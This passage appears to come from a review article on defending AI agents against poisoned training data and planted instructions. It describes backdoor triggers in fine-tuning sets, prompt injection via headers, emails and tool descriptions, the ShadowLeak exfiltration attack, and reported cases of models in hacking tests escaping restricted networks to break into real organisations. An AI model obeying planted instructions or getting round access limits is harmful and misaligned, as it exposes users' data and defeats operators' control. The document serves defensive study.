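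The attacker needs to poison a large share of the data, though. Most of the datasets were entirely poisoned, and 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. An attacker could reach that share by selling a developer a complete fine-tuning dataset, but not by posting comments on websites. For a purchased dataset, a source record is more useful than a filter because it shows who generated the answers and with which model. Draganov and colleagues also recommend auditing the model after training. When they directly questioned models with the plain version, a judge noticed something odd every time, compared with 30% of the time for a clean model. The same questions worked much less well on models with the trigger.

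Recorded agent sessions are hard to screen because a harmful action can look like ordinary work. When Boisvert and colleagues directly poisoned recordings of web tasks, the screening model that caught the most poisoned samples found 7.5% of them and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the clean ones. They also had GPT-5 mini judge the trained agents' actions as they happened. It caught every malicious call on the web tasks with no false alarms, but on the customer-service tasks, where agents routinely handle addresses and card details, it caught none and flagged 89% of the harmless cases.

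A developer could avoid some of this guesswork by discarding every recording in which the teacher contacted an address that its task didn't require. That rule would have removed the payload in these experiments regardless of the surrounding text, but it would miss a payload that sends data through an approved email tool.

Open projects disclose the most about their filtering. The projects behind the open corpora Dolma 3, FineWeb and DCLM publish their data sources and tools, which allowed Graf's team to measure how much poison gets through. Anthropic's September system card describes the company's filtering too briefly for an outsider to repeat that measurement. The large companies' crawlers and filters may also differ from Dolma 3's, so the team's estimates may not apply to them.

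### Cleaning what an agent reads

An operator can't filter the whole web in advance but can decide what the agent's fetching tool passes on. Headers are an easy place to start, since agents rarely need them and they contain about half of the known injections. Dropping all headers is safer than picking out the bad ones. Andrews found that a detector that looked only for AI-related header names would have wrongly flagged 910 sites. If a header points the agent to another file, Andrews advises treating that file as a new, untrusted page.

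The tool should also remove text that a human visitor couldn't see, and keep the markings that show whether a sentence belongs to the article, a comment or a form. A snapshot of the displayed page seems a reasonable compromise because it did well in the tests by Khodayari and colleagues.

Visible text can still mislead an agent, so some systems prevent anything the agent reads from changing its plan. Matsuoka describes one called CaMeL, which takes the steps of a task from the user's request and keeps them separate from the untrusted data used in those steps. A bill-paying agent using CaMeL could read an amount from an invoice, but a sentence in the invoice couldn't add a second payment. CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents with tools. An unprotected agent would probably have failed some of the remaining tasks too, so CaMeL's restrictions lower the completion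 rate by less than 33 percentage points.

Warnings and filters that depend on a model's judgement are easier to add but less reliable. Matsuoka cites a study by Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although many were originally reported to stop almost all attacks.

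### Memory, settings and tools

An agent's memory needs source labels for the same reason a training corpus does. Matsuoka recommends recording who wrote each note and where it came from, letting notes from untrusted sources expire, and never treating such notes as permission for anything. The agent should also ask for approval again when it acts on a remembered fact. In the bill-paying example, the note about the supplier's new bank account would carry the label "from an email", and the harness would ask the user to confirm the account before paying. These requests interrupt the user, and people who see too many of them tend to stop reading them.

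Startup files need stricter rules because the model treats their contents as the operator's own instructions. The operator can store these files where the agent can't write, sign them, and have the harness check the signature at the start of each session. The agent then can't update its own standing instructions, even when the user wants it to.

The operator can record the hash of each skill or tool description that a reviewer approves, and block any other version until someone has reviewed it. This would catch a tool whose author replaces a harmless description with a malicious one. It would also have delayed the malicious update to the email tool that had fifteen good versions first, although a reviewer would still have had to notice the one added line of code. Hashing can't detect a change on a remote server that doesn't alter the description.

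Reviewers also need to read tool descriptions together. Matsuoka cites a demonstration by Invariant Labs in which one tool's description contained instructions for the agent on how to misuse another, trusted tool. The malicious tool didn't need its own access to the user's email because the agent already had access.

When these defenses fail, an agent's permissions determine how much harm an attack can do. ShadowLeak, an attack that researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT's Deep Research in 2025, needed an agent that could both read a Gmail inbox and open web addresses. The researchers hid an instruction in an email for the agent to find private data and open a web address containing that data. The attack worked every time in their repeated tests, and OpenAI has since fixed the vulnerability. Matsuoka's general rule is that no single agent should have unrestricted access to both secrets and the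 outside world. An operator could give one agent access to the inbox and another access to the web, but that would be less convenient for a user who wants a single assistant to research a trip and check it against their emails.

Matsuoka warns that people will switch off a defence that blocks most of their work, or make broad exceptions to it. He wants developers to publish both how many attacks each defence stops and how much it reduces an agent's usefulness.

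### Why one limit on actions can do the work of several filters

To work out which defences are enough, Matsuoka considers a fleet of agents with a hidden rule to delete everything. Each of the three routes to a large population requires the same core conditions, from an implant that survives to a recovery that fails, plus some means of reaching many agents. A *cut set* is a group of conditions whose removal blocks every route. It is minimal if removing only some of them would leave a route open.

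The attack fails if the defender removes any one of the conditions common to all routes. For example, if a program outside the model reliably refuses bulk deletion, the attack fails no matter how the rule got in or what triggered it. Limiting the attack's reach takes a combination of measures. The defender has to block spread between agents, along with either the mass delivery of triggers or both compromised releases and later poisoning of clean agents.

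Scanning models and skills before installation can't catch an implant that is added later. Suppose a company scans every model and skill this way and the scanner misses nothing, so all of its agents start clean. A month later, one agent saves a poisoned document to a memory that the whole fleet shares, and an email supplies the trigger.

If the company stops scanning releases and instead installs a perfect filter on incoming messages, no outsider can broadcast a trigger. But an agent that has already picked up the attack can still send the other agents both the rule and the order to act through shared files, which the filter doesn't check.

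Ruling out every implant or trigger is impractical because it would require recognising every hidden rule, which no current detector can do. Refusing an action, keeping important files read-only and storing backups out of the agents' reach are ordinary security engineering. Backups don't prevent the first deletions, but they can keep the loss from becoming permanent.

The argument is about mass destruction and is weaker for harm that looks like permitted work. An agent allowed to pay approved suppliers can pay the wrong one, and one allowed to write software can add a subtle flaw. A limit strict enough to prevent either would also prevent the agent from doing its job.

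### Whether the limit holds

The cut-set argument assumes that every action passes through the limit and that the agent can't get around it. Incidents in July 2026 give reasons to doubt this. Matsuoka recounts how OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability on a restricted network, with some safeguards turned off. The models found an unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages, reached a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over five days. The agent had also gained permission to write to a code repository and proposed a change that could have exposed more credentials, but Hugging Face's execution policies blocked the dangerous step.

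Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own hacking tests and found that models had compromised real organisations in six runs, across three incidents. A misunderstanding with a partner had left internet access on, although the models had been told there was none. That sentence in the prompt was the only limit on their access.

Other software can bypass an agent's permission checks. In August 2025, malware in packages for Nx, a tool for building software, tried to start the coding agents on victims' computers with options that skip approval requests.

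None of these cases involved a dormant trigger, and the agents in the July tests had instructions to hack. An agent that only follows a planted deletion rule might give up after one refusal. The cases don't disprove Matsuoka's reasoning, since the limits on the agents were incomplete. But they are good evidence that operators overestimate how well their limits restrict agents, and a capable agent may find a gap in those limits.

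A second limit helps if it can fail independently of the first, but it adds almost nothing if one stolen password defeats both. In Matsuoka's example of a well-protected fleet, at least two limits outside the model block each route.

### Recovery

An operator should contain an incident before diagnosing it, because the first steps are the same for both kinds of implant. Matsuoka advises revoking the agents' credentials, blocking outgoing connections, stopping synchronisation and automatic forwarding, and making shared storage read-only. Investigators should also copy the logs, memory and settings before anyone cleans them.

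If the rule is in the model's weights, a reasonable sequence is:

1. Replace the model with a copy of known origin. Fine-tuning the suspect model is not a dependable substitute.
2. Find everything derived from it, including fine-tuned and compressed versions, adapters, and student models trained on its output, and withdraw those too.
3. Trace the poisoned documents or recordings and remove them from every dataset that a later model might use.
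4. Test the replacement in the real harness, with the trigger if investigators have found it.

Only the developer can usually do the third step, and nobody can recall copies that other people have downloaded.

If the rule came from outside content, replacing the model may achieve nothing. The operator can instead:

1. Quarantine the page, document, email or skill so that no agent reads it again.
2. Rebuild the agents' memory, summaries and search indexes from records of known origin. An old backup may contain the same planted note.
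3. Reinstall skills, startup files and settings from signed copies, and look for commands that run automatically when a session or project opens.
4. Issue new credentials for everything that the agents could access.
5. Restore network and messaging access gradually, and keep cleaned agents from synchronising with agents that nobody has cleaned yet.

Source labels make the second step much less wasteful. An operator who has them can delete what came from the bad document and keep the rest. Without them, the safe choice is to erase the whole memory, including months of useful notes.

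### Pages that no agent operator owns

An operator can clean its own memory store, but it can't clean websites that belong to others. Khodayari and colleagues place the ultimate responsibility on agent developers, who choose the model, the page format and the tools. This is a sensible default, because a developer can protect its users from a page without finding the page's owner. But it shouldn't excuse everyone else. A company that hosts a fraudulent site can take it down for every agent, while each agent developer can protect only its own users.

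Removing planted instructions would work best on platforms that host other people's posts. In Khodayari's Common Crawl sample, 25 hosts carried 2,124 planted instructions in material such as job advertisements, so a few platforms could remove many of them. But most planted instructions are on sites run by the people who wrote them, who usually would have no obligation to remove them. A fraudster who loses one site can open another, and copies of removed instructions may remain in web archives that developers use for training.

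Search engines could rank such pages lower. Google's spam policies already cover hidden text and links. Lower ranking would mean fewer agents find a page through search, which would have helped against the fake documentation site in the licence scam. It wouldn't protect an agent that follows a direct link or reads an email. Khodayari's survey didn't test either remedy.

Prevention may be easier where many sites share the same software. WordPress, for example, runs most of the comment sections that Graf and colleagues found. They suggest requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and flagging repetitive comments. Changing WordPress's default settings could protect many sites whose owners never think about AI training, but it would also make it harder to comment anonymously or without creating another account.

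Stricter filtering of training data has a similar drawback. If developers give less weight to every page with open comments, they will lose useful discussion along with the poisoned text, and small independent sites may lose the most. The choice is harder for languages with little text online. Graf's team warns that an attacker can more easily fill a large share of the available text in these languages, but developers who filter it heavily may have too little left to train on.

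A ban on planting instructions for AI systems would also affect the many people who only want AI companies to leave their work alone. The usual way to ask for this is a robots.txt file, which lists the pages automated visitors should avoid, but AI agents don't consistently obey it. Khodayari and colleagues call for a standard, enforceable way to state these preferences that software can read. If agents respected it, publishers would have less reason to plant hostile text, and any that remained would be easier to treat as an attack.
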